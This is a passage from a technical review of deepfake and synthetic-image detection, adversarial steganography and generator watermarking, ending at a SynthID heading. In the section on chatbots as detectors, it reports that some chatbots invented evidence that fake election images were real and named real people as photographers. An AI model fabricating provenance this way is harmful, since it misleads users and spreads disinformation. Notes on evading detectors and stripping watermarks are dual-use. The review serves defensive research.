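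Corvi and colleagues also found that detectors built for GAN images performed poorly on most diffusion models, and worse when images had been compressed and resized as is typical on social networks. Training on images from one diffusion model improved detection for similar models but helped much less with others, so the generalization gap also existed among diffusion models.

### A simple classifier on the features of a general vision model

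Utkarsh Ojha, Yuheng Li and Yong Jae Lee (2023) found in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* that a detector trained on ProGAN images labelled almost every diffusion image as real. They explain that such a detector learns to look for ProGAN's traces and labels any image without them as real, including diffusion images.

Their remedy was to stop the network from developing features just for ProGAN. They used CLIP, a general vision model that OpenAI had trained to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions, and left its weights unchanged. CLIP turns an image into 768 numbers, φ(x), and the detector computes

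score = w · φ(x) + b.

Training on ProGAN images and photographs sets only the 768 weights in w and the constant b. An even simpler version stores the features of the training images and gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour.

The method raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points over the best earlier detector on images from diffusion models and other generators absent from training. A linear classifier on CLIP's features, which were learned for another purpose, can't single out one GAN's fingerprint as easily as a fully trained network can. The breadth of CLIP's training also seems to matter, since features from networks trained only to recognise the objects in ImageNet transferred less well.

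CLIP-like features mostly describe what a picture shows, so a classifier that uses them can come to rely on the picture's content. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a whole-image classifier on photographs of cats and generated images of dogs, then tested it on photographs of dogs and generated images of cats. Its performance dropped sharply because it had partly learned to tell cats from dogs. They argue that modern diffusion models leave traces in only a few small areas, and that whole-image features dilute these traces. Their own detector divides the image into patches and compares their statistics with those of patches from real photographs.

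### Discriminators inside diffusion models

The main drawback of diffusion is that it takes many steps. A single large step would produce a blurred image because the model is trained to minimize squared error. Suppose that, given the noise, a pixel at the edge of a face is equally likely to be black (0) or white (255). The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 127.5, a grey that appears in neither version. Over many small steps, the model settles on one version. The first face-swap programs also produced blurred averages until programmers added a discriminator.

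In late 2023 Axel Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI did the same for diffusion in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*. They trained a fast "student" network to imitate a slow "teacher", a finished diffusion model, while also fooling a discriminator:

student's loss = adversarial loss + λ · distance from the teacher's result,

where λ sets the balance. The discriminator rejects blur, because photographs rarely look like the average of several pictures. The resulting model, SDXL Turbo, makes an image in one to four steps. Its discriminator consists of small trained layers on top of DINOv2, a general vision model with fixed weights, so it closely resembles the detector of Ojha and colleagues.

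The discriminator can also help the student outperform its teacher, because it compares the student's output with real images. Tianwei Yin and colleagues (2024) added a discriminator to their distillation method in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*. On 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, their one-step student reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 1.28, better than its many-step teacher.

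In January 2025 Shanchuan Lin and colleagues at ByteDance extended the approach to video. They took a trained diffusion model, compressed it to generate video in a single step, and then trained it against a discriminator on real videos. The resulting model produced two seconds of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels. A successor in June 2025 generated up to a minute of video in real time.

### R3GAN and whether GANs are obsolete

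Also in January 2025, Yiwen Huang and colleagues published *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, which introduced R3GAN, a plain GAN without a diffusion model. They argued that GANs had a reputation for instability because developers kept using an old objective and patching it with tricks. R3GAN's discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. Writing D for its raw score, the objective is

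min over G, max over D of E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))], with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

The generator has to do well against every real image, which discourages it from neglecting some kinds of image. Two penalties limit how steeply the discriminator's score can change, one around real images and one around generated ones. Huang and colleagues proved that training with these penalties converges if it starts close enough to the solution, which is a weaker guarantee than convergence from any starting point.

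R3GAN, which uses a modern network design, reached an FID of 2.75 on 256 by 256 pixel faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On small ImageNet pictures it reached 2.09 in a single step, which was close to diffusion models that needed dozens of steps but worse than a distilled model's 1.28. The work did not extend to large text-to-image models, the kind most people now use.

Few leading products still use generators trained from scratch against a discriminator, and a detector trained only on GAN images is out of date. Adversarial training itself is not obsolete, however. The decoder of the original Stable Diffusion was trained partly with a discriminator, and today's generators may have been too.

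### Detection on real social media

Most tests of recent detectors use the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real images wrongly flagged as the detector's threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

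For example, suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two photographs score 0.45 and 0.1. The fake has the higher score in five of the six fake-photograph pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two fakes. If we halve all the scores, the AUC stays the same but the detector catches none.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on videos, audio recordings and images that circulated on social media or that users sent to a detection service in 2024. The AUC of leading open detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. The earlier scores had been close to 1, so the detectors were now little better than guessing. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. Training the open detectors on part of the new material improved their scores, which suggests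 that outdated training data caused some of the fall.

### Five levels of difficulty

A single average score can hide the reasons a detector fails. *VIGIL* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2026) introduces OmniFake, a test collection that separates some of those reasons. Detectors train on faces from only three sources: StyleGAN2, an early version of Stable Diffusion, and a face-swapping program called SimSwap. They are then tested on five levels of images. The first level has fakes from the same three sources but of different people. The second has unfamiliar GANs and diffusion models, and the third adds other kinds of generator, including recent commercial ones and video models such as Sora 2. The fourth contains real pictures that a network has partly edited or restored, and the fifth contains material from social media and similar collections.

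Li and colleagues' detector, VIGIL, is a language model that accepts images. It first selects which parts of the face to inspect, then receives measurements of each part, taken from the frequency spectrum and fine pixel detail, and writes an explanation and a verdict. The table compares its accuracy with that of DDA (the best earlier detector in the test), a retrained version of Ojha and colleagues' detector, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had no special training. The figures for these three are averages of Li and colleagues' results at each level.

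| Level | VIGIL | DDA | Ojha's method | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same generators | 98.6% | 97.8% | 77.4% | 72.3% |
| 2. Related generators | 96.7% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| 3. New kinds of generator | 95.5% | 91.9% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| 4. Edited real pictures | 89.5% | 81.0% | 62.8% | 61.0% |
| 5. Social media | 86.0% | 80.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% |

The best detectors lost only a few points on new kinds of generator, a large improvement on the near-total failures of 2022, but they lost more on edited pictures. Ojha's method did worse on familiar generators than on related ones, probably because the tests on familiar generators include face swaps, which leave much of the picture real, while the tests on related ones use only fully generated faces. How much of the picture is synthetic may therefore matter as much as how unfamiliar the generator is.

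VIGIL also held up well when Li and colleagues damaged the images. Fairly heavy JPEG compression lowered its overall accuracy from 93.1% to 90.3%. C2P-CLIP, another detector based on CLIP, fell from 72.2% to 52.8% under compression too light for most viewers to notice. But VIGIL's result on social media is an average over four collections, and on the hardest its accuracy was only 72.2%. Even 86% accuracy would produce far too many false alarms on a platform where nearly all the pictures are genuine.

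### Commercial services and the choice of threshold

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open detectors on the same 100 images, which were chosen to be difficult. Of these, 21 are real photographs and 79 are fakes. The fakes include nearly identical face swaps, stills from video generators and photographs partly edited by a phone's AI tools. Most of the 100 images are no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The table shows all five commercial services and a selection of the other models and detectors.

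| System | Type | AUC | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.98 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 96% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.89 | 83.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.92 | 35.4% | 0% | 49% |
| Hive | Commercial | 0.90 | 30.4% | 0% | 45% |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 0.70 | 25.3% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 0.79 | 35.4% | 0% | 49% |
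| Gemini | General model | 0.70 | 51.9% | 4.8% | 61% |
| DRCT | Open detector | 0.87 | 35.4% | 9.5% | 47% |
| dima806 | Open detector | 0.66 | 100% | 90.5% | 81% |

Accuracy is misleading here because a program that labeled every image fake would be right 79% of the time. The open detector dima806 scores two points higher, but only because it labels nearly every image fake.

TruthScan and Hive err in the opposite direction, missing about two thirds of the fakes at the standard threshold of 0.5, even though their AUCs are higher than Reality Defender's. A lower threshold would catch more, but choosing one again requires labelled examples. The cautious setting may suit customers who most want to avoid false accusations. Neither service flagged any of the 21 real photographs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a service that wrongly flags 13% of real photographs would still have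 a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 21.

Neural Defend was 96% accurate. No commercial system reached 90% on the 2024 material, but that test used different images. Neural Defend missed one of the 78 fakes it judged and flagged three of the 21 real photographs as fake. With so few images, its true accuracy on pictures like these could be anywhere from about 90% to 99%.

Ten of the 36 systems had an AUC below 0.5, so they tended to score real photographs as more suspicious than fakes. Nine of these were open detectors, including published academic methods such as AIDE and C2P-CLIP. In the OmniFake tests, where Li and colleagues had retrained both methods, AIDE was right 78.9% of the time and C2P-CLIP 72.2%. The two tests also used different images, but someone who downloads a detector gets its old weights, which may perform much worse than the published method suggests.

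### What a benchmark measures

In June 2026, Pagon, Shen and colleagues questioned whether high benchmark scores demonstrate skill at detecting forgeries. Their audit, *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, used general models of video, images and speech that had not been trained to detect fakes. They kept the weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the models' internal features, much as Ojha and colleagues had done. They reasoned that if this simple classifier nearly matches a specialised detector, the benchmark mostly rewards a general understanding of video, images or speech.

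On AIGVDBench, a video benchmark with 31 generators, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.885, even though all its training fakes came from one generator, Open-Sora. The best specialised detector had 0.898, but eight of the ten leading detectors did worse than the simple classifier. On the face benchmark Celeb-DF++, the simple classifier reached 0.797, between the best detector at 0.830 and the next at 0.723. On synthetic speech, its error rate was 4.8% at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, compared with 4.0% for the best specialised system.

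Performance varied widely around these averages, depending on the generator. The AUC for video ranged from 1.00 for Open-Sora itself to 0.63 for Wan. In a further speech test, the classifier detected every sample from some generators but only 39.2% of those from DeepGram. Pagon and colleagues found that the generators that were easier to detect tended to be those whose output lay closer to the training fakes than to the training photographs or recordings. Some "unseen" generators are therefore weak tests, because the detector was trained on similar fakes.

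The audit gives good reason to doubt that complicated detectors perform well enough on these benchmarks to justify their complexity. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks can be solved without detecting forensic traces. A general model's features can include real traces of generation, and Ojha and colleagues relied on this. On Celeb-DF++, the best features came from the sixth layer of the vision model, while those from the eleventh did no better than guessing. Early layers usually represent fine texture, where forensic traces also appear. Pagon and colleagues also report the best result over all layers, which somewhat overstates the simple classifier's performance.

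### Gains from more varied training data

The best detectors of 2026 still improved on earlier ones, and more varied training data was one of the main reasons. *LOGER* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second in that year's NTIRE challenge on deepfake detection. The organisers supplied only 1,000 training images, so Wu and colleagues collected about 700,000 more from public datasets and trained each of their networks on a sample of these. They also blurred, compressed and otherwise damaged the training images.

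LOGER averages the scores of five networks. Three score the whole face, while the other two score small patches and average only the most suspicious tenth of them. For example, if 10 of 256 patches contain a trace and the others score zero, averaging all the patches leaves about 4% of the trace's strength, but averaging only the top 25 leaves 40%. The patch detector from Zhang and colleagues and VIGIL's inspection of separate facial features are also meant to avoid this dilution.

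LOGER's average AUC across five face collections was 0.926, compared with 0.904 for Effort, a strong earlier detector. The largest gain, 6 points, was on the Deepfake Detection Challenge videos, which were not in LOGER's training data. Effort was trained only on FaceForensics++, so the comparison can't separate the effect of LOGER's training data from that of its design.

Adding variety to the training data brings smaller and smaller benefits. Wu and colleagues cite research that found detection error falls as a power of the data's diversity, so each doubling of diversity removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If a doubling removed a fifth of them, an error rate of 10% would fall to 8% and then to 6.4%. Halving the original rate would take more than eight times as many sources, and halving it again would take another increase of the same size. Collecting that many sources is even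 harder when some of the generators do not exist yet.

Collins, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, trained only on FaceForensics++ and tried to get more out of that one dataset. Its fakes come with the original videos, so a detector can compare a real frame with a fake one that has the same lighting and background. Their method uses the difference between the two frames to separate the effects of manipulation from everything else in the picture.

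They also re-tested six recent detectors on 17 collections from 2018 to 2025, using the same image preparation for all of them. Differences in cropping and resizing can account for much of the gap between published scores. Their best version averaged 92.8%, against 91.6% for the strongest of the six, and did better on 13 of the 17 collections. A simpler version that adjusted about 0.03% of the general vision model's weights reached 92.0%. The gain is small, and most of the performance comes from the general model.

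### Chatbots as detectors

Many people who see a suspicious picture will ask a chatbot about it instead of using a specialised detector. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested chatbots on fake election material that its researchers had made with AI tools. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. The fakes included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a raid on a voter registration drive.

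Some chatbots also invented evidence that the pictures were real. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, told Hendrix (2026) in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that these chatbots linked fake images to supposed events and named real people as the photographers. The British fact-checker Full Fact (2026) had similar trouble when it asked several models about fake content circulating online, even after it had published articles about the claims.

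In VendorBench, OpenAI's GPT model detected 22.8% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the real photographs. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 detected 89.9% of the fakes but also flagged every real photograph as fake.

Lack of training seems to be a large part of the explanation. VIGIL is built on Qwen3-VL, a general model of the same kind, which averaged about 59% over OmniFake's five levels without special training. Training it on labelled fakes, without VIGIL's forensic measurements or its inspection of separate parts, raised the average to 82.2%. Adding both raised it to 90.6%, and a final stage that rewarded correct and consistent reasoning raised it to 93.3%. A chatbot company could therefore do much better by training its model for the task, although the model would still have to cope with new generators.

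A chatbot can also look for a label in the file instead of judging the picture. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required AI companies to include such labels in the images they generate. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that most chatbots weren't looking for them. According to Norden, Gemini was the only one tested after that date that read the labels, and this made it better at identifying AI images. When it found no label, it said so and advised the user to check other sources.

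## Moves and countermoves, and whether detection must lose

Detectors of hidden messages and synthetic media have improved for a decade, but they have repeatedly failed when the other side changed its methods. Some researchers argue that detection must eventually lose. They reason that anyone who has a detector can use it as a discriminator to train a generator, and that repeating this with better detectors brings generated images closer to real ones. Once generated and real images have the same distribution, no detector can beat chance.

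In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove the last step. At that point, no one can do better than always naming the more common source. They conclude that detectors will probably lose eventually.

Detection gets harder before that point too. The share of fakes caught can exceed the share of real images wrongly flagged by at most the total variation distance (TV), so the AUC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.68 when TV is 0.2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes how such a bound led to the claim that detecting AI text is impossible whenever TV is small. A practical detector can only do worse than the bound because, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, a crude score can lose information about the source and never adds any.

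### How close generators come to the limit

The proof by Aczel and colleagues is correct, but it applies only to a perfect generator, and their experiments suggest that their own generators were far from perfect. They trained a diffusion model on each of 19 image collections, from handwritten digits to photographs of food, and trained six detectors to tell its output from the originals. Although the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, the best detector, an ImageNet classifier retrained on each collection, was right between 93.8% and 100% of the time.

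The lowest of these figures, for handwritten Japanese characters, still implies a TV of at least about 0.88. Weaker detectors were much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the smallest network was right 57.7% of the time and the best 99.9%. Near-chance accuracy from one detector is therefore poor evidence that a generator is close to the limit.

Larger images were easier to classify. On medical scans of 128 by 128 pixels, all six detectors were highly accurate, and the generator's Fréchet Inception Distance was worse than at smaller sizes. These tests favoured the detectors, because each detector had trained on output from the same generator and nobody had trained the generator to evade detection.

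Training a generator against a detector doesn't necessarily bring its output close to the real distribution either. Matching that distribution would defeat every possible detector, but fooling one detector is much easier. In Hayes and Danezis's experiment, images that fooled one detector, called Eve, did not fool a newly trained one.

A defender can also use a generator as a detector. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* describes a method that hides part of an image, has a generator fill the gap, and compares the result with the original, because generators tend to restore their own images more accurately than photographs. When the forger's generator is available only as an online service, the method adjusts a similar public model to imitate it, using fewer than 1,000 of the service's images and under two hours on a graphics processor. The method beat earlier ones by 4.31 points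 of average precision. But the defender has to guess which generator the forger used, and the method would fail against a perfect generator.

The theory therefore does not show that detection must fail in practice. But a forger can succeed with an imperfect generator if its output evades the detectors in use.

### Adding up evidence from many images

In the earlier example, the real source produces images A and B equally often, and the generator produces A 70% of the time. If all the images are independent draws from one source, the best detector counts the As and labels the images as generated when more than about 60% are As. Its accuracy rises with the number of images.

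| Images from one source | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 98% |

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* answers the impossibility claim with this reasoning, since a suspicious account usually has many posts. It shows that the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. In the example, each extra image eventually removes about 2% of the remaining error.

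The defender needs more images to detect a better generator. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a result that the number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². If the generator improved until it produced A only 52% of the time, TV would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and 98% accuracy would take about 10,000 images instead of 100. Rare but obvious errors can be detected with fewer images. The earlier generator that makes an impossible image one time in five also has a TV of 0.2, but ten of its images are enough for 95% accuracy.

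These calculations assume that the defender knows both distributions and that the images are independent. Fifty near-copies of one picture add little evidence to the first. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a version for dependent samples, which sorts them into independent groups. A forger can also weaken the evidence by mixing generated pictures with photographs or by switching generators. If the forgery is a single picture of a politician, the defender has only one sample.

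Agarwal and Varshney base their analysis on the many pixels in a large image. They treat detection as a hypothesis test of whether those pixels come from a genuine image or from a GAN. To show what happens as generators improve, they replace TV in their bound, (1 − TV²)^(n/2), with the GAN's "oracle error", the smallest distance from the real distribution that any generator of its design can reach. With a million pixels, the bound is close to zero when this error is 0.01. If the error falls to 0.001, the bound rises to 0.61, which guarantees nothing because random guessing is wrong only half the time. Restoring the guarantee would take 100 times as many pixels. Agarwal and Varshney conclude that if people trusted only very high-resolution images, a GAN would have to be extremely accurate to escape detection.

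Detection can still work without the guarantee. Suppose each pixel is either light or dark, and the chance of it being light is 50% in photographs and 50.1% in generated images. With a million independent pixels, the best detector would be right about 84% of the time.

Treating pixels as independent can make detection look easier than it is, because a million correlated pixels contain less evidence than a million independent ones. It can also make detection look harder, because many of a GAN's errors lie in the relations between pixels, which this test ignores. The repeating patterns left by upsampling are an example.

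Agarwal and Varshney also ask how good detection must be to stop a fake from spreading. They borrow an epidemic model in which the spreading rate is β/(1 − P_e), where β is the chance that one person passes the fake to another and P_e is the chance of misjudging it. The fake stays local if this rate is below a threshold set by the shape of the social network. With a β of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, people would need to recognise the fake 60% of the time. Imperfect detection could be enough if people check what they receive and don't share it when the detector flags it as fake.

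### A game between Alice and Eve

In steganography, each side would like to know the other's method before choosing its own. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (Shi, Tondi and colleagues, 2019) studies the contest as a game in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

Alice uses a form of ADV-EMB, which adjusts the embedding costs of some pixels to mislead a detector, and she chooses what share of the pixels to adjust. Adjusting a large share fools an unprepared detector but leaves traces that a prepared one finds easily. Eve knows the method but not the share, so she has to guess it when she makes her training images. She wants the lowest detection error rate, P_E, while Alice wants Eve to miss as many messages as possible. Alice's choice does not affect Eve's false alarms, so raising P_E is the same as making Eve miss more messages. The game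 is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and such games are much easier to solve.

Shi and colleagues used Xu-Net as the detector, S-UNIWARD as the basic hiding method and a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel. They trained a detector for each of 21 shares, from 0% to 100%, and tested each one against all 21. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of stego images Eve missed.

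| Pixels Alice adjusts | Eve trained for 0% | Eve trained for 5% | Eve trained for 10% | Eve trained for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0 | 29.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| 5% | 60.3 | 30.6 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| 75% | 99.6 | 52.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither side has a choice that is best against everything the other might do. To reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, they have to choose at random with the right probabilities. Alice adjusts no pixels 47.6% of the time, 5% of them 14.0% of the time and 75% of them 38.4% of the time. Eve uses the detector trained for 5% adjustment 81.2% of the time, the 10% detector 4.0% of the time and the 50% detector 14.8% of the time. Against this mixture, each of Alice's three options gets 42.9% of her messages past Eve, so she has no reason to prefer one.

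Eve's P_E was 30.8% at this equilibrium, compared with 20.9% when Alice used plain S-UNIWARD and Eve trained for it. P_E was 29.0% when the options were more closely spaced among the small shares, where the results changed fastest. Alice therefore gained 8 to 10 points from the attack, far less than against an unprepared Eve, whose P_E reached 58.7%.

In the same experiments, each side did better when it chose second. If Eve knew Alice's share before choosing a detector, Alice could get P_E no higher than 26.7% with the original 21 options. If Alice knew Eve's detector first, Eve could get P_E no lower than 37.8%.

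Eve also tried training one detector on a mixture of images in her equilibrium proportions. With the original options, this lowered P_E from 30.8% to 20.7%, which cancelled Alice's gain. With the more closely spaced options, it lowered P_E only from 29.0% to 28.8%. Both results assume that Alice keeps her old strategy. Shi and colleagues left her possible responses for later work, because each new mixture requires training another detector. Alice also attacked only an ordinary Xu-Net, although a real opponent might obtain and attack Eve's retrained detector.

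Outside the game, each side can sometimes move second. Alice can try her image on public detectors before she sends it. Once she has sent it she can't change it, and Eve can examine a stored copy with a detector built years later. People can also run new detectors on old deepfakes, although the deepfakes may have done their damage by then.

### Attacks on detectors and ordinary damage

Published attacks have sharply reduced the accuracy of deepfake detectors. Keeping a detector secret protects it only partly, because images altered to mislead known detectors often mislead others too. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) therefore assumes that attackers have leading generators and the best known attack methods. It proposes a detector meant to resist such attacks without training on attacked images.

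Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind, on RAID, a collection of images altered to mislead seven other detectors. The detector's AUC was 0.969 on unaltered images, 0.821 at a medium strength of attack and 0.695 at the highest strength tested. With the threshold set to flag 1% of real images, the share of fakes it caught fell from 71.0% to 26.1% and then to 11.4%.

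Ordinary image processing, which may happen when a forger simply posts a picture online, also made detectors less accurate. On a large test of face swaps, BitMind's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.855 after JPEG compression and to 0.799 after the images were shrunk. An older detector, SBI, fell from 0.857 to 0.361 after shrinking, so it tended to rate real faces as more suspicious than fakes.

### Detectors that never stop training

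Miyachi and Uys argue that a detector starts to go out of date once its training ends, so developers need a process that keeps updating it. BitMind runs an open competition on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Some participants supply generated images and videos and earn more when these fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and whoever submits the best one in each round wins the reward. BitMind then uses the winning designs to develop its product. The competition resembles a GAN in which people and companies can replace either network at any time.

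To test whether updating helps, they ran three dated versions of the detector on the same images and videos from recent generators.

| Version | AUC, images | AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version had not trained on output from these generators, but the later versions had trained on output from the same families. The gains therefore show that the system can catch up with new generators, but not that it can detect them before training on similar output. The versions may also differ in design, so newer data may not explain the whole gain.

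A second test used fakes that participants in BitMind's own competition made in June and July 2026, more than two months after the April version was finished. That version caught 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos. It could not have been trained on these fakes, but the same competition also supplied training data. The test included no real media, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

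BitMind's detector did less well on Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of material that circulated in 2024. Its AUC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for videos, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial systems in the original study. The difference for images is within the margin of error. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 58% of the fake images and only 24% of the fake videos, even though BitMind had about two more years to catch up with the generators of 2024.

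BitMind has an obvious interest in good results. Miyachi and Uys took their competitors' scores from earlier publications instead of running the other detectors themselves, and they did not release their own detector's weights or its scores for individual files. But they published their testing code, offered access to the tested version through BitMind's online service, and reported the 24% figure prominently. They also acknowledged that an independent audit of public detection tools, including BitMind's, found low detection rates in practice. The unfavourable figures are probably more reliable, since the company had no reason to exaggerate them.

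Frequent updates had not closed the generalization gap either. In a test with 21 image generators, the detector was nearly perfect on 18 but had an AUC of only 0.856 on Hourglass, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels instead of a smaller internal grid. Miyachi and Uys suggest that the detector relies partly on traces left when other models enlarge that grid.

### Which side has the advantage

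Hiding a message well takes more effort than forging a picture. In SADBench, networks that hide pictures took much longer to train than detectors did. The sender also has to send shorter messages to be safer, and when she changes her method, the recipient has to change his. A forger can download a generator for free and needs no cooperation from the viewer, while the defender has to keep collecting new deepfakes and retraining the detector.

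Forgers can also adapt faster, because they can use a new generator on the day of its release. New fakes enter BitMind's competition within hours, but the versions in its study were two to three months apart. Deepfake defenders have one advantage over Eve, because they can usually make their own training examples with the same public generators. Eve may have no examples at all if Alice keeps her method private. Alice can even make detection impossible with a perfectly secure method, if there is a plausible reason for her pictures to come from a generator. A forger who wants a picture to pass for a photograph cannot prove that it is undetectable, because nobody knows the distribution of photographs.

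The number of successes each side needs may matter more than cost or speed. If a detector catches 95% of fakes and its errors are independent, a forger who posts 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. By the same arithmetic, if Eve catches only 5% of stego images, she has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 that Alice sends. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, Eve would also flag at least one picture from 40% of the innocent people who sent 50. She therefore needs to count how many of each person's pictures look suspicious.

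Someone who runs fake profiles for months is in a position like Alice's, because every new picture gives the defender more evidence. A forger who needs one picture to circulate for a day before an election gives the defender a single sample and no time to retrain a detector.

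## Marking generated images at the source, 2018 to 2026

Deepfake detectors rely on mistakes that generators make, so they need retraining whenever those mistakes change. A company that runs a generator can instead add a faint signal, called a watermark, to every picture. Anyone with the matching decoder can later use the watermark to recognise the picture.

Watermarking is also exempt from the argument that detection must eventually fail, because watermarked images always differ from real ones for someone with the decoder, however realistic they look. But watermarking only works if the generator's owner cooperates.

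### A hidden message that has to survive

A watermark is a hidden message, but its owner, unlike the sender of a steganographic message, doesn't need to keep its existence secret. A company may announce that all its pictures carry a watermark, and mainly needs it to be invisible to the eye and hard to destroy. Zhu and colleagues place steganography and watermarking at two ends of a spectrum, and designed HiDDeN for both.

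HiDDeN's encoder and decoder train together to minimise

message error + λ₁ · change to the image + λ₂ · penalty for being recognised by the adversary.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of invisibility and secrecy. One version of the noise layer, which damages images during training, kept a random square of the marked image and replaced everything else with the original photograph. This makes the message harder to recover than erasing the rest would, because the decoder has no indication of which parts still carry the mark. Another version cropped the picture to 3.5% of its area, and the decoder still recovered the message with high accuracy.

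A watermark can survive such damage because it is short, so each bit can be repeated many times across the image. If damage leaves each copy of a bit correct only 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 independent copies is still right 98% of the time. A steganographer who hides 0.4 bits per pixel has only 2.5 pixels per bit, while one version of Google's watermark has about 1,900 pixels per bit.

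In 2019, Matthew Tancik, Ben Mildenhall and Ren Ng of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced StegaStamp, which extended the design to printed pictures. It hides 100 bits in a photograph, and a phone camera can read them from a print or a screen. To prepare the decoder for this, the noise layer imitates a tilted viewpoint, blur, shifts in colour, camera noise and JPEG compression. Error correction leaves 56 bits for data, enough for a code that links to a web page.

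### Marks built into the generator

The accidental fingerprints that GANs leave are of little use for tracing a generator that nobody has sampled. In 2020 Ning Yu and colleagues proposed letting each generator's owner choose its fingerprint. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, they used a network like StegaStamp to hide the same bits in every training photograph, then trained GANs on the marked photographs in the usual way. The network's decoder could read the bits in the GANs' output, probably because the discriminator could easily have recognised generated images that lacked the mark.

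This method required a new training run for every new fingerprint. In a second paper, Yu and colleagues made the fingerprint an input that adjusts the generator's filters, so after training once, a developer can produce a new copy with its own 128-bit fingerprint almost immediately. Yu and colleagues suggested giving each person who downloads the model a different copy and keeping a list of who received which, so that a harmful picture could be traced to the copy that made it.

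Tracing a picture to one of many copies of a generator takes stronger evidence than showing that the picture is synthetic. A decoder returns bits even for an unmarked picture. If it returns 100 bits that behave like coin tosses, the chance that at least 75 match a particular mark is about 3 in 10 million. But if the developer has released a million copies, each with its own mark, the chance of matching at least one is about one in four. Requiring at least 85 matching bits lowers this to about one in four million.

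Real decoders do not behave exactly like coin tosses. In *SynthID-Image*, an account of Google's watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn that false-alarm rates calculated as if they did can be misleading. They instead count false alarms on large sets of images. Even a correct match identifies only a copy of the generator, which someone may have stolen or passed on.

Researchers soon adapted the idea to diffusion models. The original code for Stable Diffusion added a watermark as a separate step, which users could switch off by editing the program. Stable Signature, developed by researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria in 2023, instead builds the mark into the model's weights. It retrains the part of the model that enlarges a small internal grid into a finished picture, so that every picture carries a chosen 48-bit mark. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics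 processor. The method still detected the mark in more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, at a calculated false-alarm rate below one in a million. However, anyone with an unmarked copy of the retrained part can put it back and generate pictures without the mark.

Tree-Ring, a 2023 method from the University of Maryland, writes a pattern of concentric rings into the frequency spectrum of the random noise from which a picture is generated. To check a picture, the owner runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the rings in its spectrum. The rings can still be detected after the picture is rotated, because its spectrum rotates with it and concentric rings look the same at any angle.

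Tree-Ring watermarks make the starting noise slightly unusual. Gaussian Shading, from 2024, avoids this by using encrypted bits to choose the noise. The proof that each picture keeps its usual distribution resembles the one for sign flipping. Gowal and colleagues point out that such schemes can still make a generator's output less varied. If a company uses the same key and message every time, all its pictures start from related noise, even though each one looks normal on its own.

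### SynthID

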